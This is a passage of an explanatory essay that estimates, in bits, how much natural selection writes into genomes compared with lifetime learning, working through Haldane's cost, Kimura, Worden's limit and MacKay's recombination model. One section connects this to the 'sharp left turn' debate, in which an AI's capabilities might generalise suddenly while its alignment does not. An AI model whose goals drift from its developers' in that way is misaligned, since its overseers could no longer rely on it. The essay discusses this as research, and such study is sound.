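# How much natural selection writes into genomes, compared with what a brain learns in a lifetime

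## What does it mean to count evolution and learning in bits?

Natural selection adapts living things to their surroundings by changing a population's DNA over many generations, while learning does so by changing one brain within one lifetime. Learning is plainly faster, but measuring how much faster requires a unit that applies to both DNA and brains. The usual choice is the bit, the unit of information theory. Much of the confusion in such comparisons comes from counting different things and calling them all bits.

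### The genetic terms

A genome is all the DNA in a cell. DNA consists of two strands wound around each other, each a long chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four types written A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C always faces a G, so either strand determines the other. Two facing letters make a base pair, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. A gene is a stretch of this sequence that helps to specify a trait. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* puts the number of human genes that code for proteins at roughly 20,000.

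People's genomes differ at many places. An allele is one of the versions of the DNA at a given place, and each person inherits two, one from each parent. New alleles come from mutations, which are changes in the DNA sequence, often caused by copying errors during cell division. Only mutations in eggs and sperm can reach the next generation.

At the genetic level, evolution is a change in how common alleles are in a population. Macmillan's textbook page *Evolution is a change in allele or genotype frequency over time* gives the example of an allele for blue eyes that goes from 200 copies in one generation to 300 in the next while the population stays the same size. That change alone counts as evolution. The example is simplified, since eye colour depends on several genes. A generation is one round of reproduction, which in humans takes two decades or more.

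Two processes can move an allele's frequency in this way. Natural selection does so when an allele affects survival or breeding, so that its carriers leave more offspring on average than other people. Genetic drift is change due to luck, as when some carriers happen to have large families and others have none. Drift matters most in small populations, where a few lucky families make a large difference. Either process can carry an allele to fixation, when every member of the population has it and no alternatives remain. Under drift alone, and without new mutations, an allele's chance of reaching fixation equals its present share of the population, so an allele at 20% has a one in five chance.

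### The bit

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. In general, picking one of *M* equally likely options takes log₂ *M* bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* describes a bit in terms of selection, as "the ability to eliminate half the possibilities".

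If half of a population's alleles at one place in the genome are for blue eyes and half are for brown, and some generations later all of them are for blue, the change amounts to one binary choice, or one bit. The size of the population does not matter, because a million people with the same allele carry copies of the same bit, just as a million printed copies of a book contain one book.

Bits measure how much a process has specified, regardless of how important each choice is. A bit that decides eye colour counts the same as one that decides whether an embryo develops.

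### Departure from chance

In the blue-eyed example, drift alone would have made the whole population blue-eyed half the time, so the final state does not by itself show that selection did anything. We have to compare it with what would have happened without selection.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) measure the information selection contributes by comparing how a population would evolve with and without it. Suppose a population starts with two eye colours, and its history is run many times from that same start. Without selection, blue takes over in half of the runs. If selection makes blue take over in every run, it raises the probability of blue from one half to one and contributes exactly one bit. If it raises the probability only to three quarters, it contributes about 0.19 bits. If the probability stays at one half, selection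 contributes nothing, even though every run still ends with only one eye colour.

The general formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write ψ(*u*) for the probability of an outcome *u* with selection and φ(*u*) for its probability under mutation and drift alone. The information is then

*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂ [ψ(*u*) / φ(*u*)].

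To get the number of bits, we work out how many times more likely selection has made each outcome and take the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. We then average the logarithms, weighting each by how often its outcome occurs with selection.

Suppose selection allows only one particular nucleotide at each of *n* places in the DNA. Without selection, and with mutation equally likely in all directions, all 4ⁿ possible sequences at those places would be equally probable. Selection leaves only one, making that sequence 4ⁿ times likelier. This increase amounts to log₂ 4ⁿ = 2*n* bits. Ten such nucleotides make 20 bits, or one sequence out of about a million. The rest of the DNA, which selection doesn't affect, adds nothing however long it is, because its letters would be different if the same history ran again.

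Selection is rarely so exact. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues followed a population of 40 in which one allele gave its carriers a 5% advantage, while mutation kept turning each allele into the other. After 500 generations, a randomly chosen individual was more likely to carry the better allele, but far from certain to, and the information in its genotype (its DNA) stayed below the one bit that a choice between two alleles allows. A bit can also be spread over many places in the genome where selection shifts allele frequencies only slightly, so counting the places that selection has fixed can miss some of the information.

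The formula can be applied at three levels: the state of the whole population, the genotype of an individual, and the phenotype, meaning the individual's observable traits. The amount of information can only shrink or stay the same from each level to the next. DNA has to encode whatever selection specifies about a body, so the phenotype cannot hold more selected information than the genotype. Any upper limit proved for the population therefore also applies to the genotype and phenotype.

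The number of bits credited to selection depends on what would have happened by chance, and the time span used to judge chance can change the count several-fold. Suppose a new allele is present as a single copy in a population of 100 organisms that each carry one copy of the gene. Drift alone would fix it one time in a hundred, so selection strong enough to make fixation certain contributes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Over a very long time, though, mutation would have switched the site back and forth between the two alleles, and chance would have left it in either state about equally often. Against that baseline, the same fixed allele represents only one bit. Both figures are correct, but they compare selection with chance over different time spans.

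The write rate is the number of bits that selection adds to a population's genomes in each generation. Yudkowsky estimated that it is at most about one bit for mammals, but warned that his own simulation had not borne out his calculations. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restated his 1995 result that the rate for any part of an organism is typically a small fraction of a bit.

Many letters of DNA can change or matter even when the write rate is low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose a programmer writes software in which many bits appear at random, many others follow from earlier bits, and he can choose only *K* bits himself. In one sense the result contains at most *K* bits of meaningful choice, yet far more than *K* of its bits may do something useful. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. When a cell's machinery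 duplicates a whole gene and the copy then mutates, the genome gains a second highly structured protein with much less selection than specifying each letter afresh would take. Departure from chance measures the choices selection made, not how much working DNA they produced.

### Four ways to say how much a system learns

When people say that a genome, a brain or a computer "learned" some number of bits, they may mean any of four quantities. Capacity is the most information the system could hold. Inflow is how much data it receives, retention is how much it still holds afterwards, and transmission is how much reaches a successor.

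A camera watching a bird feeder might have a 128-gigabyte memory card, which holds about a trillion bits. In ten hours of filming at 10 million bits per second, it records 360 billion bits. That evening, a program replaces the film with one yes-or-no entry for each second, bird or no bird, which takes 36,000 bits. The owner then phones a colleague with the day's total number of visits, somewhere between 0 and 1,023, which conveys ten bits. All four numbers are valid answers to how much the camera learned that day, and the largest is about a hundred billion times the smallest.

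The same four counts exist for genomes and brains:

| Count | Bird camera | Genome of a population | Brain of one animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 trillion bits | 2 bits for every base pair | the most its connections could store |
| Inflow | 360 billion bits | births, deaths and failures to breed | everything the senses deliver |
| Retention | 36,000 bits | departure from chance | what experience has changed and time has not erased |
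| Transmission | 10 bits | the DNA in eggs and sperm | what others pick up by teaching, imitation, language or records |

The human genome has three billion base pairs, which at two bits each gives it a capacity of 6 billion bits. Writers often quote a figure of that kind as the information in a human being, but Hledík and colleagues treat it as the conceivable maximum and think the genome likely contains far less, since much of the sequence is to some degree random. Genome size is also a poor guide to content across species. NHGRI's *Genome* entry, updated in March 2026, describes the lack of any consistent correlation between genome size and the complexity of the organism as still puzzling.

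The most common mistake in comparing evolution with learning is to compare different kinds of count, such as the information a genome retains and the information that enters the eyes. The resulting ratio is enormous but a poor measure of learning, because nearly all of what the eyes take in leaves no trace. A like-for-like comparison sets what a genome retains against what a brain retains, and treats transmission separately. In a genome, the amounts retained and transmitted are nearly the same, because parents pass on the same store that selection changes. A brain can retain far more than it passes on to others.

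### The outer and the inner loop

That difference is easiest to see if we treat evolution and learning as nested loops, one process running inside another. The outer loop slowly shapes a learner, and the inner loop is the learning that this learner then does. In animals, the outer loop is natural selection and the inner loop is lifetime learning, the changes that experience makes in one individual's brain.

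In each turn of the outer loop, a new generation of animals begins life with brains that their genomes helped to build. Each animal learns throughout its life, and everything in its brain disappears when it dies. Some animals leave more offspring than others, so allele frequencies shift a little, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. If what an animal learned helped it to breed, the alleles that made it a good learner spread, but the content of the learning, such as where the water was, does not enter the genome.

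Humans pass on information through teaching and books as well as through genes. Each generation receives part of what the previous one learned, so it can start further along. What people learn in their lifetimes therefore accumulates over centuries, even though each learner dies.

Steven Byrnes points out in *Sharp left turn discourse* that people have basically the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools, yet they now make nuclear weapons. Human capability may have outrun genetic change because evolution built a sufficiently general learner, or because that learner was so much faster than evolution. If generality was enough, a much slower learner would have got there too, given time, and the ratio between the rates of learning and evolution explains little. If speed mattered, the explanation depends on the size of that ratio and on the share of learning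 that outlives the learner, the factor Quintin Pope emphasizes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*

The answer matters to the dispute over the sharp left turn, the hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalise suddenly and widely while its alignment (the fit between its goals and those its developers intend) does not. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares uses human evolution as the central analogy for this hypothesis. If a general learner was enough to cause the jump in human capabilities, AI training that produces one could bring a similar jump. If the jump depended on the ratio, the human case is a guide to AI only where AI development contains a comparable gap.

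## Why was natural selection thought to write about one bit per generation?

The estimate of about one bit per generation came from counting the deaths that selection requires. Selection changes a population only when some members leave fewer descendants than others, and a species can lose only so many offspring without dying out. Biologists first worked out how many deaths it takes to replace one allele with another, and then how many bits each replacement represents.

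### The cost of replacing an allele

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made the argument in "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990). He began with a problem familiar to cattle breeders. Perhaps one cow in a hundred has all the qualities a breeder wants, but cows reproduce so slowly that the breeder can't cull even half of the females.

Haldane illustrated the same limit in nature with the peppered moth. Until about 1800, pale moths did best in England because they were hard to see against pale lichen. Smoke then killed the lichen in industrial regions and blackened the tree trunks. Birds ate the pale moths, and an allele for dark wings spread. Bernard Kettlewell found in the field that the frequency of the more conspicuous type could halve in a single day. Haldane wrote that if ten other independently inherited traits had come under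 equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type (a half to the tenth power) would have survived. The species would presumably have died out, though it could well have survived ten such episodes in different centuries.

To put a number on this, Haldane counted selective deaths, those that would not have happened had everyone survived as well as the best type. Among babies born in one London district, about 95.5% survived birth and the first month, compared with 98.5% of those in the best range of birth weights. So of the 4.5 deaths per 100 births, 3 were selective and 1.5 would have happened anyway. A failure to breed also counts as a selective death, because a child who is never born changes the next generation as much as a child who dies.

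The cost is easiest to derive for a haploid population, whose members carry one copy of each gene instead of two:

1. Suppose the population has *N* members and a fraction *p* of them carry the better allele. The other (1 − *p*)*N* members lack it, and each has an extra chance *s* of dying as a result. That makes *s*(1 − *p*)*N* selective deaths in one generation.
2. These deaths raise the better allele's share of the population by about *sp*(1 − *p*).
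3. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives *N*/*p* deaths for each unit of increase in *p*. The strength of selection, *s*, cancels out.
4. Adding up *N*/*p* over the whole climb, from a starting frequency *p*₀ to 1, gives −*N* ln *p*₀ deaths, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Strong selection causes more deaths per generation but finishes sooner, so the total number of deaths hardly depends on *s* as long as *s* is well below 1. The starting frequency of the better allele matters much more, because while the allele is rare, many deaths raise its share only slightly.

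Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, works through a population of 1,000 in which the better allele starts as a single copy and everyone without it is 1% less fit. In the first generation, about 10 individuals die because they lack the allele. By the time it is fixed, these selective deaths total about 6,900, which is the population size multiplied by −ln(1/1,000), or 6.9. If the allele starts at 1 in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population size. A population of 10,000 would then need 92,000 selective deaths, spread over however many generations the replacement takes.

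Mammals carry two copies of most genes, which usually means that replacing an allele takes more deaths. For a better allele that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, Nelson gives a total of 18.4 populations' worth of deaths if one copy confers half the benefit of two. If the allele helps only those with two copies, the total rises to about 10,000 populations' worth, since nearly all early carriers have one copy and gain nothing from it.

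Haldane took 30 times the population size as the typical number of selective deaths needed to replace one allele. He also judged that a species could bear selective deaths of about 10% of its population per generation over the long run, so he estimated that evolution replaces about one allele every 300 generations. The 10% was a guess for which he had no evidence, but later authors kept repeating it (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2021, *Substitution load revisited*).

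### From deaths to bits

Measured by departure from chance, selection that is certain to fix an allele starting at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 contributes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. In a haploid population, this requires 9.2 populations' worth of deaths, which takes 92 generations at Haldane's rate of 10% of the population per generation. Selection therefore writes roughly 0.14 bits per generation. With Haldane's typical figure of 30 populations' worth of deaths, it would take 300 generations, or about 0.04 bits per generation.

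In the haploid case, the number of selective deaths per bit doesn't depend on the allele's starting frequency, *p*₀. Fixing the allele takes ln(1/*p*₀) populations' worth of deaths and adds log₂(1/*p*₀) bits, so the ratio is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Each time the allele's frequency doubles, selection adds one bit and takes 0.69 populations' worth of deaths. The write rate, in bits per generation, is therefore the selective deaths per generation, as a fraction of the population, divided by 0.69.

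The geneticist Motoo Kimura linked deaths to information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while it replaces one allele with a better one. He put that load at 0.199. Dividing by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, converts this to about 0.29 bits per generation. On that basis he estimated that higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began, about 500 million years ago. The two figures are consistent if a generation lasted about a year and a half on average.

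Kimura derived the 0.199 from a hypothesis, not from counts of deaths in any species. The hypothesis is that evolution adjusts mutation rates and the dominance of alleles to keep a population's total loss of fitness as small as possible. If it is wrong, the 0.29 bits and the 10⁸ bits lose their basis, but the conversion rate between deaths and bits still holds.

The rate is one bit per generation when selection removes half of the offspring. If all offspring of the best type survive but only half of all offspring do, the best type doubles its share in one generation. The physicist David MacKay, whom Worden quotes, read Kimura as setting a maximum of one bit for each generation in which a population can double.

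### Worden's limit

Worden reached a similar ceiling in 1995 by counting bits in bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. What he called genetic information in the phenotype measures how much a population's range of observable traits has narrowed. A species with a mean weight of 50 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg gains one bit if it evolves until the standard deviation is 5 kg. A population with an even mix of blue and brown eyes also gains one bit if it evolves to have only blue eyes. The measure applies to whole populations, not to individual animals.

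Suppose each pair of parents has *N* offspring on average (*N* no longer stands for population size). If the population stays the same size, two of them survive to breed, so selection can pick at most one in every *N*/2. Worden's limit is this choice measured in bits, log₂(*N*/2), which is one bit per generation with four offspring per pair and two bits with eight. All the species' traits share this limit, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

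The limit is easy to prove for a species that reproduces asexually and has no mutations. Worden spent most of the 1995 paper arguing that it also holds with sexual reproduction and with finite or partly separated populations, but he has since conceded that the paper's mathematics was not rigorous. The limit also applies only to long-run averages. For example, a single gene could in principle switch off eye development in moles, which have little use for eyes, while the instructions for building eyes stayed in the DNA. Descendants that moved above ground might then recover their eyes within a few generations, gaining far more than a few bits of visible design.

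Worden expects real rates to fall well below the ceiling. His example is a new trait that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%, such as a fish's organ for detecting electric fields. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in a trillion, so the trait has to evolve in steps. Worden divides it into ten steps of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. About one individual in 16 has any given step by luck. With a 2% advantage, that group needs roughly 130 generations to grow to half the population, and then the next step can begin. The ten steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

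That example leaves out the time each useful variant takes to appear, which would lower the rate further. However, it also assumes the steps happen one after another. Interdependent parts of an organ may well evolve that way, but a thicker coat and a better enzyme can spread at the same time. The figure of 0.03 bits therefore describes one trait, and a species improving several traits at once could gain more in total.

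Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, introduced the limit to readers interested in machine intelligence. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he asked whether billions of years of natural selection add up to more than human intelligence can do. He considered two parents with 16 children, of whom only two can survive and breed if the population is to stay steady. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation. He estimated roughly one bit for mammals, which corresponds to four young per pair. He acknowledged that many mammals have more than four, but said selection doesn't perfectly eliminate all but the fittest.

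Yudkowsky stressed that the one bit is shared by the whole gene pool, so alleles compete for it. Suppose one allele gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more. An animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the weaker allele loses ground through deaths unrelated to its own effect. In the comments, he applied the limit to the brain, arguing that its core learning algorithms must fit within 25 megabytes, his bound on all the meaningful DNA in a human. After his simulation failed, he told readers not to rely on the calculation behind that bound.

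Yudkowsky believed that the argument about the 16 children went back to Kimura's work in the 1950s, but a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, credits Worden. The page does not settle whether the limit is correct. It concludes that Worden either made a mistake or relied on extra assumptions that the simulation did not include.

### The assumptions in the derivation

Haldane's formula treats the better allele's rise as smooth and certain, which is reasonable only when selection is strong compared with drift. A new allele starts as a single copy, and its first few carriers may happen to have no children. An allele with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time. If its chance of fixation under drift alone is 1 in 10,000, selection that raises that chance to 2% contributes only about 0.12 bits per new allele, not the 13.3 bits it would contribute if fixation were certain.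 Haldane largely avoided this problem by assuming that the allele was already present at a low frequency when a change in the environment made it useful.

The derivation also counts the deaths selection requires at each place in the genome separately, then adds them up. An animal that dies because it lacks the better allele at five places is therefore counted five times. This makes little difference when few alleles are spreading at once, but with thousands it could greatly overstate the number of deaths required.

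Finally, the figures depend on what share of offspring can be lost to selection. Haldane's 10% gives about 0.14 bits per generation in the haploid example, while one bit requires selection to remove half of all offspring. This share accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates, and nobody had measured it when Haldane and Kimura wrote.

### Objections and replies

Haldane's limit became a dilemma when biologists compared it with the number of differences between species. Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since humans and chimpanzees split. At one replacement per 300 generations in each line, selection could have produced about 3,300 differences between them, but their genomes have some 30 million fixed single-nucleotide differences. In 1968 Kimura responded with the neutral theory of molecular evolution, according to which most such changes don't affect fitness and spread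 by drift, so they require no selective deaths. Other biologists concluded that the limit was wrong.

Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* objects that Haldane's reasoning fits only hard selection, in which an animal dies if it falls below a fixed standard, however its neighbours are doing. Under soft selection, animals compete for a limited number of places. If a pond can feed 100 fish and 1,000 hatch, 900 will die whatever genes the fish carry, and selection only influences which ones. Replacing an allele then need not shrink the population. This answers Haldane's worry about extinction, but the number of surplus offspring still limits how many deaths can contribute to selection.

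Warren Ewens made a different criticism in 1970, aimed at the comparison with an ideal individual. Nelson repeats an example of this comparison from the biologist George Williams. Suppose better alleles are spreading at 10,000 places in the genome, and at 1,000 of them a typical animal has genotypes that each lower its fitness by 1%. An animal with the best genotype everywhere would leave over 23,000 offspring for every one left by the typical animal, which is impossible for a mammal. Ewens argued that with so many alleles spreading independently, the chance that any animal has all of the best ones is practically zero, so the right comparison is with the fittest individual actually alive.

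Ewens estimated that the fittest member of the population he considered would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If that member can be at most 10% fitter than average, and each allele gives a 1% advantage, the population can complete a replacement about every 20 generations instead of every 300. At 13.3 bits per replacement, that is more than half a bit per generation. Replacements could be even more frequent if each allele gave a smaller advantage.

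Matheson and colleagues point out that Ewens's calculation removes the ideal individual from the argument but doesn't refute Haldane's count of deaths. Joseph Felsenstein, whom they list among those who challenged Haldane's logic, rederived the limit in 1971, as did Masatoshi Nei. Both assumed that each adult has *k* offspring left after unavoidable deaths. One of these must survive to replace the adult, so selection can remove only the rest. The shortest possible time between gene replacements is then −ln *p*₀ / ln *k* generations, where *p*₀ is the gene's starting frequency. With *k* = 1.1, to match Haldane's 10%, and a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000, this is 97 generations.

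In bits, this is Worden's limit. Dividing log₂(1/*p*₀) by the time between replacements gives log₂ *k* bits per generation, whatever the starting frequency *p*₀. Here *k* is the number of offspring per parent, or *N*/2 for a pair with *N* offspring. The limit is 0.14 bits with *k* = 1.1 and one bit with *k* = 2. Matheson and colleagues remark that women do not easily have more than 20 infants. Even if every woman had 20 and selection determined which of them survived, the limit would be log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits per generation.

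The remaining question is how large *k* is in practice. Matheson and colleagues made what they describe as the first estimate from data, using an earlier experiment that grew 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small annual plant, under eight combinations of climate, water and crowding. They treated the death rate of the best genotype in each condition as unavoidable and counted any deaths beyond it as selective. The selective share ranged from 8.5% to 95%, and in six of the eight conditions it was well above Haldane's 10%. Converting the two extremes with the same formula gives a ceiling that ranges from at least 0.13 bits per generation to more than 4.

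Those results show that 10% is not a general rule, but they don't establish the figure for mammals. The plants came from across Europe, so they differed more than neighbours in a wild population would, which may have inflated the selective share of deaths. The team checked this by comparing genotypes in pairs and found that genetic distance barely predicted that share. They also caution that wild plants probably suffer more random deaths, and that species with fewer offspring may give different results.

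The biologist P. J. Darlington thought Haldane's cost was too high. He compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that several conditions lower it, including strong selection, a small number of large changes, and replacement within small local groups that then displace other groups. But he found the remaining cost so heavy that complex organisms in changing environments never finish adapting. He thought most species were just a little better than their competitors for the time being.

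John Maynard Smith questioned adding up deaths separately for each allele. In a 1976 model he supposed that disadvantages compound, so that an animal lacking ten good alleles is more than ten times worse off than an animal lacking one. Deaths then fall mostly on animals that lack many good alleles, and each death advances several replacements at once. Matheson and colleagues reply that Maynard Smith also switched from the ideal individual to the fittest one alive, and that this change, which was Ewens's argument, may be what removed the dilemma from his model. The idea that one death can serve many alleles does not depend on that model. MacKay found that sexual reproduction could raise the write rate far above one bit if many alleles each add a little to fitness, an assumption that Worden rejects as unrealistic.

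## Can sex and weak selection raise that limit?

MacKay published his model in 1999 and repeated it in the chapter "Why have sex?" of his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Sex matters here because it gives a child a mixture of its two parents' DNA, through a process called recombination. An asexual organism inherits a copy of its single parent's whole genome, apart from new mutations.

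### MacKay's model

Each genome in the model has *G* sites, and each site is either good or bad. An animal's fitness is its number of good sites. Biologists call this additive fitness, because each site contributes the same amount whatever the other sites are. In every generation, reproduction doubles the population, and then the fitter half survives to breed. Each pair therefore has four young, of which two survive, so Worden's limit for this species is one bit per generation.

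Suppose *G* is 10,000 and the first genomes are random:

1. The number of good sites varies like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000, and the standard deviation is half the square root of *G*, or 50.
2. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The survivors therefore average 5,040 good sites, and the animals that die average 4,960.
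3. The survivors' children also average 5,040. Recombination deals out the parents' sites in new combinations, so the children again differ widely, and some have more good sites than either parent.
4. The next round of deaths can therefore raise the average by nearly the same amount again.

An animal that dies in the first round has on average 80 more bad alleles than one that survives, so each death slightly advances thousands of replacements. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, which grows as the square root of *G*. With a million sites instead of 10,000, the first round would add 400 good sites instead of 40.

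The gain shrinks as good alleles become common, because the animals then differ less. If a fraction *p* of sites have the good allele, the standard deviation is √(*Gp*(1 − *p*)), and adding up the gains gives a climb of about 2√*G* generations, or roughly 200 for 10,000 sites. This assumes that the population mixes its genes fully each generation and is large enough (here, at least several hundred animals) to lose few good alleles by drift. If each child has only two parents, the children vary somewhat less, and the climb takes about 250 generations.

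Without recombination, the same number of deaths adds far fewer good sites. In a population of 1,000 asexual animals with random genomes, the fittest has about 5,160 good sites. Its descendants double their share of the population each generation, and after ten generations the whole population descends from it. The average has then risen by 160 sites, compared with about 400 in a well-mixed sexual population. No variation remains, so any further gain requires new mutations.

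An asexual genome descends through a single line of ancestors. If half of the young die each generation, a surviving line can at most double its share each time. After *t* generations, selection can therefore make a genome at most 2ᵗ times likelier than mutation alone would have, which is a gain of *t* bits. In a sexual population, each site has its own line of ancestors. Each site is still limited to one bit per generation, but thousands of sites can each gain a small fraction of a bit at the same time.

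MacKay concluded that a population can gain up to about one bit per generation through mutation alone, and on the order of √*G* bits with recombination. Worden takes *G* to be about 100 million for humans, which would allow about 10,000 bits per generation.

### Two counts of the same climb

These figures depend on how bits are counted. According to Worden, MacKay measured the information in a genome by its number of good sites, so the first round of deaths adds 40 bits. Measuring departure from chance instead gives a much smaller number at first, even summed over 10,000 sites. After that round, an animal has the good allele at any given site with a probability of 50.4%, compared with 50% by chance.

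The formula that connects the two counts appears in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Chris Watkins. Watkins imagines a geneticist, Alice, who wants to send a message out of prison. She can only catch wild fruit flies and breed them selectively in her cell. On an agreed day she releases the last generation, and her colleague Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. Bob may catch only one because each fly has to contain the information needed to build a fly. The most information Alice can send this way measures how much selection can put into a genome.

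Watkins's flies have *L* two-state sites, which play the part of MacKay's *G*. If selection has raised the probability of the intended state to *p* at every site, a fly carries at least

*L*(1 − *h*(*p*)) bits, where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The function *h*(*p*) measures the uncertainty remaining at one site, which is one bit when *p* is a half and zero when *p* is one. When *p* is close to a half, the expression is about 2.9 × *L*(*p* − ½)². For 10,000 sites and a *p* of 0.504, this gives 0.46 bits. A million sites also give 0.46 bits, because the smaller shift at each site exactly offsets the larger number of sites. Choosing the fitter half as parents gave one bit, but recombination then broke up some of the combinations that selection had favoured.

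So the departure from chance begins well within the one-bit limit, but it grows with the square of the shift. Moving a site from 50% to 51% adds about 0.0003 bits, whereas moving it from 80% to 81% adds about 0.02, some 70 times as much. For 10,000 sites and complete mixing, the climb goes as follows:

| Generation | Average number of good sites | Departure from chance, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
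| 1 | 5,040 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5,400 | 46 |
| 50 | 6,940 | 1,120 |
| 100 | 8,580 | 4,100 |
| 150 | 9,650 | 7,830 |
| about 197 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the early generations the total is about 0.46*t*² bits after *t* generations, so the rate passes the limit of one bit per generation in the second generation. It peaks at about 76 bits per generation near generation 120 and averages about 50, or half the square root of *G*, over the whole climb. Counting good sites instead gives 5,000 bits in the same time, or 25 per generation. The two counts differ in when the information arrives and by a factor of two in the total, but both give a rate on the order of √*G*.

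### Is additive fitness realistic?

In a 2022 postscript, Worden argues that MacKay's model is irrelevant to any living species, mainly because it treats fitness as additive. How well a protein works depends on how it folds, which is a complicated function of the whole DNA sequence that encodes it. In an additive model, swapping any good site with any bad one would leave the protein working just as well. Cells also depend on chains of chemical reactions in which a separate enzyme controls each step. If one enzyme fails, the chain stops, so fitness is at least a product of the parts, which is zero if any part is zero.

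The argument from products is weaker than it looks when all the parts work. If each bad allele lowers a chain's output by 1%, an animal with three bad alleles has an output of 97.03%, compared with 97% if the losses were added. More importantly, both rules rank the animals in the same order, and in MacKay's model only the ranking decides which animals breed, so the same animals would survive and the population would gain the same number of bits.

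The argument holds where parts are useless on their own. If a new sense organ needs five components before it detects anything, an animal with four of them is no fitter than an animal with none, so selection cannot favor the components until all five occur together.

MacKay's rate therefore depends on how much interactions between genes, which geneticists call epistasis, slow down selection on the variation that a population actually has. Barton (2017), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, showed that a standard theory of inherited traits, the infinitesimal model, still works when genes interact, as long as a trait depends on so many sites that selection on each is weak compared with drift. He found that epistasis had surprisingly little effect on the response to selection, even when it caused a substantial share of the genetic differences between individuals.

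A 2015 study of a wild monkeyflower, *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, helps to explain why. An allele whose effect depends on the genetic background can still have an average effect across the population, and selection acts on that average. For most traits in these plants, interactions between genes increased the variation that these average effects explain, which should speed up the response to selection. The interactions reduced it at some combinations of allele frequencies, and evidence from other species is limited, according to the study.

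Simulations give mixed results on how interactions between sites (epistasis) affect the response to selection. In *Family-based selection*, interactions between pairs of sites slowed the response, but the simulated population still reached a similar level within 100 generations. *Optimizing progeny size and number of crosses under genomic selection* simulated 50 years of a breeding programme and found that, with 200 offspring per cross, the average gain was 2.39 without epistasis and 3.48 with a high level of it. This work counts against the claim that interactions make the additive model useless for existing variation, but it doesn't test whether selection can assemble a new organ quickly.

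Worden also argues that sex cannot speed up the spread of a trait. In his example, a 40-bit trait evolves in steps over about 1,300 generations. With a million sites, he says, MacKay's limit would be 1,000 bits per generation, so the same trait could have evolved within one generation. He can think of no way for that to happen.

MacKay's model does not predict this. With a million sites, the climb takes about 2,000 generations. Any group of 40 sites takes equally long, so it gains on average 0.02 bits per generation, slightly less than the 0.03 in Worden's example. The rate for the whole genome is high because the other 999,960 sites are changing at the same time. Worden is right that sex doesn't make a single favoured variant spread faster, but his limit is supposed to cover the total for all traits.

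In this model, the information gained can exceed Worden's limit even by his own measure. If each of MacKay's 10,000 sites controlled a separate visible trait with two versions, like the blue and brown eyes in Worden's example, the population would gain 10,000 bits in about 200 generations, which is far more than one bit per generation.

Worden also objects that the model allows only about *G* levels of fitness. Naming one of 10,001 levels takes about 13 bits, so he thinks the genome can express hardly more than that. He overlooks how improbable some levels are. A random genome would have all 10,000 sites good only once in 2 to the power of 10,000 tries, so reaching that level takes 10,000 bits of selection. Hledík and colleagues simulated a similar trait, the sum of 1,000 two-state sites, in a population of 40. Selection held the trait 88 bits away from chance, although naming one of its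 1,001 possible values takes only 10 bits.

Worden's remaining complaint is that MacKay never properly defines his information, and this is a fair criticism of counting good sites. Worden adds that only a privileged observer could tell which sites are fit. Watkins's prisoner example avoids the problem because Alice and Bob agree on the code beforehand, and information is measured by how much of Alice's message Bob can recover.

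Watkins reached a similar conclusion about sex. He asked how much of Alice's message can persist while mutation keeps corrupting it. With a mutation rate of one in 1,000 per site, his formula gives a ceiling of about 115,000 bits for a sexual population with a long enough genome. An asexual population that keeps a short genome free of errors can hold only about 700 bits. But Watkins scores flies by how many sites agree with an ideal genome, the additive assumption that Worden attacks. He presents his result as the most that selection could achieve with the most favourable kind of fitness, and says he doesn't know whether genetic codes that come near it would evolve. In the slides of a later talk, *Precision of adaptation*, he adds that using this capacity requires distributed codes, in which many sites each carry a little of the information.

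One of Worden's objections limits MacKay's result even for existing variation. MacKay starts with both alleles present at every site, each at about 50%. But good alleles are rare compared with bad ones, and a population may wait many generations for a mutation to produce one. Once the good alleles have taken over, the population can improve only as fast as mutation supplies new ones. The rate of √*G* therefore applies only temporarily, while a population has plenty of useful variation.

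### A bound for any kind of selection

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that does not depend on additive fitness or on any other particular form of selection:

Δ*D* ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

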